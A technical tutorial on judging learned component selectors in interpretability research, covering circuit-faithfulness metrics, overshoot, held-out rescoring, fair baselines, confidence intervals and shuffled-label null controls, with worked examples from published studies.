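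CPR = the sum of (pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ) × (fᵢ + fᵢ₊₁) / 2,

and CMD is the same sum with |1 − f| in place of f. Here are two invented rankings, measured at only five sizes to keep the arithmetic short:

| Share of parts kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.67 | 0.85 |
| Ranking B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

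For ranking A, the four strips of area are 0.03, 0.13, 0.66 and 0.85, which add up to 1.67. This gives A by far the higher CPR, even though ranking B recovers 90% of the margin with a tenth of the parts and then matches the network at every larger size, while A recovers 60% at that size and then overshoots. With the earlier margins of 4.0 for the whole network and 0.5 with everything overwritten, a faithfulness of 2.4 corresponds to a margin of 8.9, more than twice the network's own.

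The sizes also carry very unequal weight. In the benchmark's grid, sizes from 20% to 100% of the parts make up 80% of the width. Sizes up to 5%, where the engineer's ten components out of 200 would fall, make up about 5%.

Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR may suit a search for circuits that make the network do a task well, while CMD may suit an attempt to explain how the network behaves, including its errors. One series of circuits cannot serve both aims if it overshoots much. If a series has a CPR of 2.08, its curve lies on average about 1.08 above the line, so its CMD must be at least 1.08. But for the name-completion task on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, they report a CPR of 2.08 and a CMD of 0.01 for one gradient-based method. The two figures must therefore come from different series of circuits. A researcher could get such a pair from one set of scores by keeping the most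 helpful parts for CPR, and the parts with the largest effects in either direction for CMD.

### A record score and what it contains

Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution trains on the same margin that the benchmark scores. At publication, its ranking of connections led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead ranged from 46% to 343% across all combinations of network and task. The leaderboard uses the private test set, so leaked examples are unlikely to explain its lead.

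The area under a faithfulness curve that never rises above 1 cannot exceed 1, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 is overshoot, as is at least 0.95 of the runner-up's 1.95. The circuits that scored 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, whereas Arad and colleagues list a CMD of about 0.7 for random rankings. The 5.6 is still a correct CPR, and the same method might do well on CMD with a different training target or selection rule. But the score does not mean that the method recovered nearly three times as much of the network's mechanism as the runner-up.

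Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. The margin has no upper limit, so a large overshoot at some sizes can hide a shortfall at others. The area uses a linear scale, so large circuits dominate it. To address these flaws, they added a second metric, Compactness, which uses the share of examples on which the cut-down network still prefers the right answer to the wrong one. This share cannot exceed 1, so overshoot does not raise the score. Compactness averages the share over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the parts counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

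On the validation data, the method's ranking of connections had a CPR of 6.59, against 1.56 for a standard gradient-based ranking. The gradient-based ranking did better on Compactness, scoring 0.93 against 0.83. A variant of the method that favoured small budgets in training and used a simpler optimiser reached 0.94 on Compactness, about level with the gradient-based ranking, and had a CPR of 5.89.

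The clearest evidence of same-metric circularity comes from an experiment in which Arora and colleagues trained the method towards five different targets. These are averages over ten tasks, for rankings of whole attention heads and layers:

| Training target | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| The margin, as in the benchmark | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| The probability of the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Smoothed accuracy, which levels off once the margin is large | 1.19 | 0.53 |
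| Similarity to the full network's output | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |

CPR ranged from 0.96 to 1.67 depending on the training target, while Compactness barely changed. All five versions were about equally good at keeping the right answer with few parts, and the extra 0.7 of CPR came from training on the scored quantity. The two lowest CPR scores are close to 1, which is roughly what a circuit that matched the network at every size would get.

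A high CPR does not show that a ranking is wrong, either. For four tasks (addition, hours, months and weekdays), Feucht and colleagues had already used interventions to identify neurons in Llama 3.1 that help compute the answer. Arora and colleagues checked how early each method's ranking reached those neurons. The figures are averages over the four tasks:

| Method | CPR | Compactness | Known neurons |
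|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, a calculation with no training | 1.13 | 0.52 | Ranked well above chance |
| Differentiable binary masking, trained on the margin | 3.48 | 0.23 | Ranked no better than chance |
| Matryoshka Attribution, trained on the margin | 5.94 | 0.49 | Ranked as high as by integrated gradients, or higher |

Differentiable binary masking had three times the CPR of integrated gradients but failed to find the known neurons, and its low Compactness was a warning sign. Matryoshka Attribution overshot even more but did find them. With a different optimiser setting, however, it also did no better than chance.

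Transfer between tasks also supports the method. Arora and colleagues found that a ranking learned on one task often worked on another, for example between subtraction, addition and months. These tasks gave high ranks to the same two attention heads, which earlier research had linked to arithmetic. Overshoot cannot account for the transfer, because the researchers measured it by whether the right answer survived. However, they used the same intervention as in training, which leaves open whether the full network depends on those heads.

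### Removing the circuit instead of keeping it

That question needs a different experiment. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, studied networks that contain backups, which become active when another part fails. Faithfulness can miss them, because the test keeps the circuit and overwrites everything else. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also did the reverse, overwriting the circuit and leaving the rest of the network to respond:

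kill = (margin of the full network − margin without the circuit) / (margin of the full network − margin with every candidate part overwritten).

With the earlier margins of 4.0 and 0.5, suppose that removing the circuit lowers the margin to 2.95. Kill is then (4.0 − 2.95) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.3. The same circuit could have a faithfulness of 0.8 if backups elsewhere can perform much of the same computation.

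A circuit can also have a high kill because it contains components that every task needs. A second measure, net, corrects for this by subtracting the average kill the same circuit causes on the network's other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced the circuit recognition score (CRS) to summarise each curve. It caps every value at 1 and averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, overwrites random sets of parts and learns which sets do the most damage. They ran it once, with no tuning for each task, on twelve combinations of network and task from the benchmark, and compared it with the Matryoshka Attribution circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but most of its lead came from overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92 (lower is better), and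 on kill and net. Matryoshka Attribution still led on faithfulness as summarised by CRS, because its curve rose earlier. These comparisons cover only rankings of whole parts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not test the ranking of connections that scored 5.6, where the overshoot is necessarily larger.

Removal tests can favour a method trained with the same kind of removal. JuntaLearner overwrites the chosen set during training, and kill measures the effect of doing this. Matryoshka Attribution overwrites the rest, as the faithfulness metric does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that these training objectives explain much of the pattern in the results. Arora and colleagues found the same effect within a single method, where training Matryoshka Attribution in either direction gave the best scores on the metric for that direction. The CMD result is stronger evidence than the kill result because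 neither method was trained on CMD.

In their main experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested three language models on five tasks each. They report these average scores, all summarised by CRS:

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, "tuned" | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one configuration per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

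The "tuned" row has an error described earlier. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried 24 to 76 configurations on each combination of model and task, using the CRS results so far to decide what to try next. For each combination and each measure, they reported the configuration with the highest CRS. They calculated the scores on examples held out from training, but they describe no separate set for choosing among the configurations. The row is therefore a best-of-K score, inflated by the selection, and some or all of its lead of 0.02 to 0.06 over the row below may be luck.

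The second row is safer, although they also chose that configuration by its median CRS across the same five tasks. It beats Matryoshka Attribution by 0.10 on kill and 0.12 on net, and choosing among similar configurations would not easily explain gaps that large. The two methods are level on faithfulness. Matryoshka Attribution ran with its published settings, without a comparable search.

### Other metrics that training can exploit

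Image classifiers provide a more extreme case. To explain why a classifier sees a dog in a photograph, many methods rank the pixels by importance. The insertion test starts from a blank image, adds pixels in order of rank, and averages the classifier's confidence along the way. The deletion test removes the top pixels first, and a good ranking makes the confidence fall quickly. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, built a method that maximises the insertion score directly. They also counted how much of that score survived when they disabled the internal channels that had supported the classifier's prediction on the original photograph. These are the results on 3,000 ImageNet photographs with a classifier called VGG16:

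| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion score left without the original channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard method on insertion | 0.487 | 0.114 | 42% |
| Direct maximisation of insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 79% |
| The same, limited to changes that keep the internal activity close to the original | 0.512 | 0.117 | 36% |

Direct maximisation gave the best insertion score and the worst deletion score of the methods compared. Most of its insertion score did not depend on the channels that the classifier had used on the photograph. Disabling the same number of random channels barely changed the scores, so the other methods' scores dropped because the disabled channels were the ones the classifier had used.

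Zhang and McMillan then ran the maximisation on a completely black image, and VGG16 still predicted the requested object 94.7% of the time. A black image contains nothing to explain, so the information can only come from the mask, where the boundary between black pixels and background colour can form a pattern that the classifier recognises. The restricted version in the last row produced the requested object only 0.1% of the time.

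Directly maximising the metric does not always have this effect. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), a separate network learns to rank pixels by maximising the area under the insertion curve. Møller and colleagues report that its rankings also do well on two other measures, one of which tests whether the ranking stays stable when the image changes slightly. The rankings also pass a test of whether they change when the classifier's weights are randomised. Part of the difference may be that Zhang and McMillan optimised a new mask for every image, which allows more freedom than a single network that must produce all its rankings by one learned rule. These checks do not show whether the classifier uses its original channels on the masked images, so they do not rule out the problem Zhang and McMillan found.

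A learned selector can also encode the answer in which inputs it selects. Suppose one network sees a whole photograph and picks a single pixel to pass on, and a second network must name the animal from that pixel. If they train together, the first can learn to pick the top-left pixel for cats and the bottom-right pixel for dogs. The second then gets nearly every new photograph right, although neither pixel shows an animal. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues described this problem in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). Their check replaces the second network with one trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it has not learned the code. The engineer's selector cannot encode answers this way because it keeps the same ten components for every question, but a selector that chose a new ten for each question could.

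A faithfulness score can mislead even when nothing has trained on it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took pairs of equal-sized circuits and scored each circuit by how closely its output matched the full network's on 100 validation examples. They then checked, on 100 other examples, how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the one with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the full network less often in 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method.

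Some of these reversals are probably noise, since two circuits that differ by a point or two are hard to tell apart on 100 examples. In a related test on circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing known ones, the average loss from following the score was only one to four points on the four language-model tasks.

On a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues found that the score favoured the worse of two edited circuits in 4% of pairs when they overwrote the rest of the network with values from another example, as is usual, and in 53% when they overwrote it with zeros. Chance cannot explain this difference. The average loss in the reversed pairs was about 26 points. They argue that overwriting changes the inputs to the remaining parts, so a circuit can score well by coping with artificial inputs. When they restored selected signals from the intact network, 96 of 100 persistent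 reversals disappeared. They had picked those 100 cases, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause reversals but not how often they do.

### Rescoring with something that training never used

The general test is to score the finished selector again with a metric, judge or intervention that had no part in fitting or choosing it. American researchers do the same when they compare gains on a state's own test with gains on the national one. For the engineer, the procedure is as follows:

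1. Before training, write down a second measurement and the reason for trusting it.
2. Fit the learned selector, and a comparison selector that did not train on U.
3. Score both on held-out questions with U and with the second measurement.
4. Compare the learned selector's lead on each.

The lead matters because two metrics rarely share a scale, so a fall in score from 0.81 to 0.74 may only mean that the second measurement is stricter. Suppose the learned selector scores 0.81 on U and 0.74 on the second measurement, while the comparison selector scores 0.72 on both. The learned selector's lead has shrunk from nine points to two. If the two selectors give different results on about 15% of 400 questions, each lead has a standard error of about 1.9 points, and the change in the lead has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two leads vary independently. A fall of seven points is then unlikely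 to be chance, and the two-point lead is the better estimate of what the learned selector adds.

Several measurements are available to the engineer, and each can reveal a different problem:

| Second measurement | What a smaller lead would suggest |
|---|---|
| Replace the other 190 components with their average activity instead of switching them off | The ten work only when the rest are silent |
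| Switch off the ten and keep the 190 | The ten can do the task, but the full system does not depend on them |
| Count agreement with the full system's answers, including its mistakes | The ten reach right answers by a route of their own |
| Ask people to mark answers in free text | The ten exploit the answer format |

An engineer who only wants a cheap system can ignore the second and third rows.

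The second measurement must not share the first one's flaws. In machine translation, some systems generate many candidate translations and output the one that an automatic metric rates highest when it treats the other candidates as reference translations. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) found that, compared with human ratings, a metric overestimated the quality of translations that it or other neural metrics had helped to choose. Switching to a different neural metric therefore still gave a biased score, and the researchers needed human judges. Choosing with several metrics together produced translations that people rated higher than those chosen with one.

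One additional check may not be enough. Zhang and McMillan tested another restricted version of their method, and its dependence on the original channels looked normal, with 42% of the insertion score left. But on black images, it still produced the requested object 95% of the time.

The engineer also has to keep the second measurement out of development. If the engineer uses it to choose which of five selectors to ship, or to decide when to stop changing the code, it becomes part of the training target and is no longer an outside check.

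### When optimising the metric is the right thing to do

There is a good argument for training on the metric. Many explanation methods start from general principles instead of a task. A complete method gives scores that add up to the change in the model's output between a baseline and the real input. A linear method, applied to a model that is a sum of simpler models, gives the sum of their scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that a method with both properties can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to small changes in its input. Arora and colleagues report that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues responded by calling for "a method that directly optimizes the task", and present Matryoshka Attribution as such a method. It has neither property, because only the order of its scores matters.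 Adding 5 to every score changes their total but not the selection.

The argument holds when the metric measures exactly what someone will use the result for. For example, a bank might want to know whether its decision on a loan would change if the applicant earned £5,000 more, which it can find out by changing the income and running the model again. A method that trains on this question and answers it correctly for new applicants does what the bank needs, so b is zero by definition. The same is true for an engineer who only wants a cheaper system that still answers correctly.

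The argument is weaker when the aim is to learn how a network works, because no single number measures that. Faithfulness, kill and agreement with the network's mistakes each test one consequence of having found the right parts, and a selector can score well on one without scoring well on the others. Training on the metric is still allowed, but the score on that metric is no longer good evidence of success.

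Even for a practical task, the quantity a method is trained on has to match its use in detail. CPR and the insertion score average over many set sizes, while the engineer needs only one size. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the largest area gives the best set at every size if the best sets are nested, meaning that each contains all the smaller ones.

Interacting components can violate this condition. Suppose component A alone scores 0.55, B or C alone scores 0.30, B and C together score 0.80, and A with either of them scores 0.60. Over sizes one and two, a ranking that starts with A totals 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, and one that starts with B and C totals 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10. Training on the area therefore puts A first, and an engineer who keeps two components gets 0.60 instead of 0.80. If the size is fixed in advance, training at that size avoids the lower score.

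## Does the learned selector beat a plain ranking?

A learned selector sometimes beats a plain ranking, but many leads shrink or disappear on held-out data when the ranking is well chosen. A held-out score of 0.66 does not by itself show how much the training contributed. If sorting the 200 components by one number and keeping the top ten scores 0.65, the weights, extra features and tuning have together added 0.01.

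A plain ranking has no weights that training could fit to the metric, so the learned selector's lead over it is the part of the score that learning added. The ranking also helps to expose leaks. When a leak is closed, a fitted selector can lose much of its score, while the score of a ranking that never uses the answers is unchanged. In Bajemon and Rochet's audit of AI search engines, for example, the ready-made relevance model stayed at 0.393 while the leading fitted model fell below it.

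The most natural ranking, by each component's measured effect f(j), can leak the answers because f(j) depends on them. The engineer therefore has to recompute f(j) inside each fold, as for the learned selector. A ranking that uses no answers, such as one by the size of each component's weights, is also worth running. It will probably score lower, but it picks the same ten components in every fold, so closing a leak cannot change its score on the 400 questions.

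### Setting up a fair comparison

The two methods need the same conditions, or the lead will include differences that have nothing to do with learning:

- **Inputs.** The ranking uses one of the learned selector's own features, computed from the same training folds.
- **Scoring.** Both methods keep ten whole components, and the engineer scores them on the same held-out questions with the same metric.
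- **Choice of ranking score.** The engineer names the score before seeing any results, or chooses it in the inner loop. Trying eight rankings on the held-out questions and reporting the best one overstates the ranking, and reporting the worst one overstates the selector's lead.
- **Tuning.** If the ranking has settings, such as how to switch a component off when measuring its effect, they get the same inner-loop search as the selector's settings.
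- **Ties.** With 320 training questions, f(j) moves in steps of 0.31 points, so several components may tie for tenth place. The engineer needs a rule for this in advance, such as averaging over random orders.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) reports that the rule about ties changed a conclusion. An earlier version had recommended one selection method over another, but the difference came from the other method's first choice, where all the candidates were exactly tied and rounding error determined which one was chosen.

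### A floor and a ceiling

Two more reference points show how much room there is for any selector. The floor is a random selection, which means drawing ten components at random, scoring them, and averaging over perhaps 50 draws. The ceiling is an oracle, a selector that chooses with the held-out answers in view. No real method can do that, but the oracle lets the engineer calculate

share of the available gain = (score − random) / (oracle − random).

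If random sets average 0.40 and the oracle reaches 0.85, the ranking's score of 0.65 achieves 56% of the possible gain over random, and the learned selector's 0.66 achieves 58%. If the oracle reached only 0.67, the learned selector would have almost no room to improve on the ranking. The engineer cannot try all 22 quadrillion sets, so the oracle is the best set found by a search. Its score also includes luck on the held-out questions, so the true ceiling may be lower than 0.85.

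Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured both limits for CLIP, a model that sorts images into categories named in words. A common way to improve its accuracy is to make 64 randomly cropped copies of each photograph, called views, and average the predictions of the views on which the model is most confident. They looked at the photographs where a better choice of views could help, because the averaged answer was wrong but at least one view gave the right one. On these, accuracy was 17.2% with random views, 20.2% with the confidence ranking, and 84.0% with an oracle that knew the right category. The ranking beat random views by 3.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 4.7), which is 4.5% of the oracle's gain over random views.

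Choosing the photographs by their errors could itself have produced a low figure, because it favours photographs on which the confident views are wrong together. To prevent this, Sukumar and Thayasiyam used a random half of each photograph's views to decide whether to include it in the test and took the measurement on the other half. The result was the same.

The selector won 4.5%, but a better one may be unable to win the other 95.5%, because the oracle knows the answer to each photograph and no usable rule does. The 4.5% also covers only the difficult photographs, where the confidence score placed a correct view above an incorrect one 50% of the time, compared with 79% across all photographs. Calculating the share over all questions could hide this kind of failure, because most of the score would come from questions that almost any selection gets right.

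### Reading a one-point lead

Suppose the engineer cross-fits both methods on the 400 questions. The learned selector gets 264 right and the ranking gets 260, for scores of 0.66 and 0.65. On the training questions the scores were 0.74 and 0.68, so the selector's lead has fallen from six points to one.

Both methods were tested on the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ affect the lead. If they differ on 60, with the selector winning 32 and the ranking 28, the standard error of the lead is √60/400, or 1.9 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 3.4. A simple 95% interval for the lead runs from −2.8 to +4.8 points.

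That interval is still too narrow, because the five training sets overlap. If the selector's leads in the five folds were 4, −3, 3, −3 and 3 questions, the Nadeau–Bengio correction gives an interval from −7 to +9 points, using the multiplier of 2.78 for five folds. The engineer can't tell from these data whether the selector is better or worse than the ranking. Even by the simple formula, it would take about 5,800 questions for the interval around a one-point lead to exclude zero.

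These invented results, in points, cover the main cases:

| Lead on training questions | Lead on held-out questions | 95% interval | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 to 9 | Learning found something that the ranking misses |
| 1 | 1 | −2 to 4 | The two methods keep nearly the same ten components |
| 6 | 1 | −7 to 9 | Most of the training lead was luck |
| 6 | −5 | −9 to −1 | The fitted weights do harm |

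The learned selector beats the ranking by six points on the training data but by only one on held-out data, so the engineer should probably use the ranking, which takes less compute and is easier to explain. But the interval for the held-out lead reaches +9, so the selector could still be usefully better, and a test with more questions might show it.

### Wins, ties and losses

Smola's study contains all of these outcomes. Testing a new language model on every benchmark is expensive, so Smola chose a few benchmarks to run and predicted the model's scores on the rest from the correlations among earlier models. The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the remaining scores that the predictions explain. The plain ranking takes the benchmarks with the highest average correlation with all the others. A method called facility location instead adds one benchmark at a time. It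 credits each benchmark in the collection with its closest match among those chosen:

F(S) = the sum over all benchmarks j of the highest correlation between j and any member of S (counting negative correlations as zero).

On the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that 5,452 models had taken, the average R² on held-out models was:

| Subjects chosen | Facility location | Plain ranking | Random choice |
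|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| 5 | 0.919 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.886 | 0.911 |

When choosing a single subject, facility location and the ranking picked the same one. With five or ten, the ranking did worse than random choice because it kept adding subjects similar to those it already had. The comparison therefore needs a random baseline, which was harder to beat here than the ranking. Across 32 combinations of data set and number of benchmarks, facility location significantly beat the ranking in 22 and random choice in 16, and was never significantly worse than either. Smola paired the methods on 50 matched splits and used the Nadeau–Bengio interval, which was 2.6 times as wide as the usual one.

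These wins depended on having enough data. When Smola estimated the correlations from a tenth of the models, about 545 on MMLU, facility location still had an R² of 0.918. On a collection pooled from nine leaderboards, a tenth was about 12 models, most of whose scores were missing, and facility location's R² fell to 0.137, compared with 0.142 for random choice. The two other selectors that Smola ran did no better.

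One of the selectors can do well on the training data and still fail on held-out models. It picks the benchmarks that would give the highest R² if the estimated correlations were exactly right. On BenchPress, a collection of 83 models with two-thirds of the scores missing, the expected R² from five benchmarks was 0.756. The R² on held-out models was −0.085, which is worse than always predicting the average. On MMLU, the expected R² was 0.921 and the actual R² was 0.920.

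Reinforcement learning gives a clearer example of ties. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by having it write five answers to each problem, checking them automatically, and reinforcing the better ones. They trained every version 12 times, pairing runs that had the same random seed. Ordinary training on all the answers raised the average test score from 42.0 to 49.8. Eight other methods kept only the answers that looked most useful or gave them more weight. These methods scored between 0.90 points below and 0.08 points above ordinary training, and the intervals for all eight differences included zero. Over the first three seeds, the best method was one that kept the highest-scoring half of the answers, but over all 12 it scored 0.4 points below ordinary training.

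Some of the methods discard answers, which also reduces the amount of training. To separate these effects, Liang and colleagues added matched controls that discard the same number of answers at random. In three comparisons on another version of the model, the targeted choice scored 53.8, 53.4 and 52.9, against 54.3, 50.9 and 52.3 for the random controls. Each average comes from three seeds, and the control that scored 50.9 varied by more than three points between seeds, so even the 2.5-point lead could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues do not claim that the methods are equivalent to ordinary training. One interval ran from −3.3 to +1.6, so a useful gain remains possible.

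In circuit discovery, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing connections from the same kind of scores. The standard greedy method works backwards from the network's output, adding the highest-scoring connections that link up with those already chosen. The new method uses integer linear programming to find the connected set with the highest total score, combined with adjustments chosen on validation data. On the public test sets, it beat the greedy method in four of six cases on each of the benchmark's two metrics. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a third of the time, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. In one case, the new method led by 0.019 on validation data but trailed by 0.003 on the test set, as measured by CMD, the distance from the full network's behaviour.

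Nikankin and colleagues found that the exact method was much better at raising the total score but added little faithfulness. They attribute this to errors in the scores. A more powerful search cannot correct these errors and may exploit them. An engineer whose learned selector ties with a ranking may therefore gain more from measuring the components' effects on more questions than from a better training method.

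### When the baseline is too weak

A learned selector can also win because the ranking it is compared with is poor. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the choice of ranking score alone can make a very large difference. They studied latents, the thousands of small units into which a tool called a sparse autoencoder divides a language model's internal activity. They used each of six rules to choose up to ten latents per task, then switched off the chosen latents on held-out prompts and measured how much the log-probability of the model's answer changed.

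One rule ranks latents by attribution, an estimate of how much switching each one off would change the answer. In all 28 combinations of model and task, it produced larger effects than rules based on correlation, a rank test or a regression coefficient. Its average effect on the four models was 36 to 400 times that of the regression rule. It also produced larger effects than FDFI, a more elaborate test of importance, in 23 of the 28 combinations, but this lead is less certain because the interval for its average included zero.

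The attribution rule looks for the set with the largest total effect. Because it adds up separate scores, that set is one end of a ranking, so the whole difference is between two plain rankings. Someone who compared a learned selector only with the regression rule could report a large win that a better ranking would have matched. Attribution had an advantage in this test because it estimates the quantity that Guo and colleagues measured, while the other rules look for association. For the same reason, the engineer should use f(j) as the main baseline, not a component's average activity.

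Researchers can also weaken a baseline by leaving it untuned. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019) reran published experiments on neural networks that recommend products or films, and added carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked. In six of seven cases, the neural network did not consistently beat the simple methods. In one case, recommending the most popular items to everybody was the best method on some measures. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural approaches published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. It attributed this to researchers choosing and tuning their baselines poorly.

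In neural architecture search, where a program looks for the best neural network design, the important baseline is random search. It is stronger than a random selection because it tries many random designs and keeps the one with the best validation score. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on both benchmarks tested. The engineer can run a similar baseline by drawing random sets of ten, scoring each on the training questions, and keeping the best, with the same number of system runs as the learned selector uses. If the learned selector only ties with this baseline, its training procedure adds nothing to random search.

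*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this comparison for programs that use language models to write and improve code. With $20 per problem, the best of many independently generated programs matched or beat the result from ShinkaEvolve, a much more complex system, on four of nine mathematical problems. Showing the model a random sample of its earlier working programs raised this to six of nine. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the individual results are uncertain.

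Unequal inputs can easily distort such a comparison. On the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes expert hints, but in only one of three runs without the hints. A rival method given only the plain prompt would have looked worse because it lacked the hints.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared search methods that design ways of using a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. The selected designs scored well on validation data, but on the test set all of them did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers from the model. The searches evaluated each design only three times, so they mostly picked designs that had lucky runs. The majority vote was not chosen for its validation score, so selection had not inflated that score.

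A baseline can have fair inputs but fewer tuned settings than its rival. Sukumar and Thayasiyam built a selector that combines the confidence ranking with crop size, and used cross-fitting to set the weight given to crop size and the number of views to keep. Its accuracy averaged 64.2% over 15 data sets, compared with 63.2% for the confidence ranking at its published settings. Cross-fitting protects the 64.2% from inflation, but the number of views the ranking kept was not tuned. Sukumar and Thayasiyam acknowledge that part of the gain could come from this difference. Replacing the usual confidence formula with another fixed one raised the baseline to 63.6%, which removed about four-tenths of the lead.

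There is also evidence that crop size carries a real signal. The better crop size alone separated correct views from incorrect ones on a data set, the larger the gain tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.95, or 0.88 when the separation was measured on different images. Fitting the number of views would not produce that pattern. Comparing the selector with a confidence ranking that uses a tuned number of views would still be the most direct test.

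### What a win leaves open

A learned selector can beat a good ranking on new questions by exploiting the metric. Ranking by f(j) also uses the metric, but it scores one component at a time, while the selector can search for combinations that the metric scores too highly. In circuit discovery, overshoot alone can put a trained selector far ahead, so the engineer also needs to check the lead on a second measurement. A tie doesn't rule out this problem, since both methods may have kept the same components that the metric scores too highly.

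The winner can also change with the choice of tests. Liang and colleagues ranked the same nine trained versions of a model by two averages. One covered five mathematics tests and one science test, and the other gave equal weight to mathematics, logic and science. The rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so methods that led on the first average tended to trail on the second. Some of this may be noise, because each version had only three seeds, but a lead on one kind of question may not carry over to others.

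Even if the learned selector really does beat the ranking, that does not prove the fitted weights were necessary. Suppose components A and B can each do the same job. Switching off either one alone doesn't change the score, because the other takes over, so both have a measured effect of zero and the ranking drops them. A learned selector may keep one of them, but so may a greedy method with no weights, which starts with no components and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the training score most. To choose ten components, the greedy method tests 1,955 sets on 320 questions, which takes about 626,000 runs of the system for each fold, compared with about 64,000 for the ranking.

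If the greedy method matches the learned selector, the gain came from judging components together, not from the training. However, the greedy method may never choose two components that are useful only as a pair, because adding either one alone does not raise the score. A learned selector is most likely to have a real advantage when such pairs exist.

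## How can you tell whether the defences worked?

The engineer can test the defences by running the whole pipeline on data that contain nothing to learn, where the score should be at chance. The test must include every step from the raw questions to the reported number, including the split, features, tuning and scoring. A stable score is not enough, because Baygin and colleagues point out that if the split uses the wrong unit, repeating the cross-validation with new random folds reproduces the same error each time, so the scores can agree closely and all be too high.

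### Shuffling the answers

Suppose the 400 questions are multiple-choice, with options A to D, and each letter is the right answer to 100 of them. A null control then works as follows:

1. Pool the 400 right answers and deal them out again at random, one to each question.
2. Delete everything that the pipeline computed from the old answers, including the components' effects, the tuned settings and any folds that balance the letters.
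3. Run the pipeline from the start on the shuffled answers and record the cross-fitted score.
4. Repeat with at least 20 different shuffles and average the scores.

Guessing scores 0.25. The standard error is about 0.022 for one run and about 0.005 for the average of 20 runs, so a 20-run average of 0.29 is clear evidence of a leak. An average slightly below 0.25 is normal, because a letter that is too common in the training folds is too rare in the held-out fold, and a selector that favours it does a little worse than guessing. If most right answers were B, the chance score would be higher, since a system that always answers B would often be right.

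Step 2 matters most. Suppose the engineer shuffles the answers but keeps the saved table of effects, measured with the real answers on all 400 questions. The old effects have no connection with the new answers, so the pipeline scores 0.25 and the leak goes undetected. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) repeated the nested cross-validation and tuning on 200 shuffles but kept the features and folds fixed. That is sound only if nobody used the patients' severity scores to make the features or folds. If the engineer saved the letter the system gave in every run, recomputing the effects only requires marking those letters against the shuffled answers, with no new runs.

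Related questions need the same shuffled answer in the null control. If a question appears in both a training fold and the held-out fold, and its two copies get different shuffled answers, luck on one copy no longer carries over to the other and the control misses the leak. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (Alve, 2026) applies this rule to studies that measure a few dozen people many times, by shuffling labels between people rather than between measurements. In simulated studies with no real effect, a test that treated every measurement as independent gave a false positive in 70% to 80% of studies. Shuffling labels between people did so in 2.5% to 10%, against a target of 5%.

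In the brain-connection study by Rosenblatt and colleagues, the leak inflated scores most where there was no real signal. A null control, which shuffles the answers, therefore tends to exaggerate a leak's effect. This makes the leak easier to detect, but the inflation measured on shuffled answers can't be used to correct the score reported on real ones.

Testing on shuffled data misses some leaks. The engineer cannot rerun 30 rounds of looking at scores and changing the code, and Alve notes that the test cannot correct for such choices. A score at chance also doesn't prove that none of the features are stand-ins for the label.

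### From shuffled scores to a p-value

The same runs can show whether the pipeline found any signal. Suppose the engineer tries keeping only two components, and this smaller system scores 0.29. The permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1),

where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that scored at least as high as the real run. If one of 19 shuffles reaches 0.29, p is 2/20 = 0.10. If seven of 199 do, p is 8/200 = 0.04.

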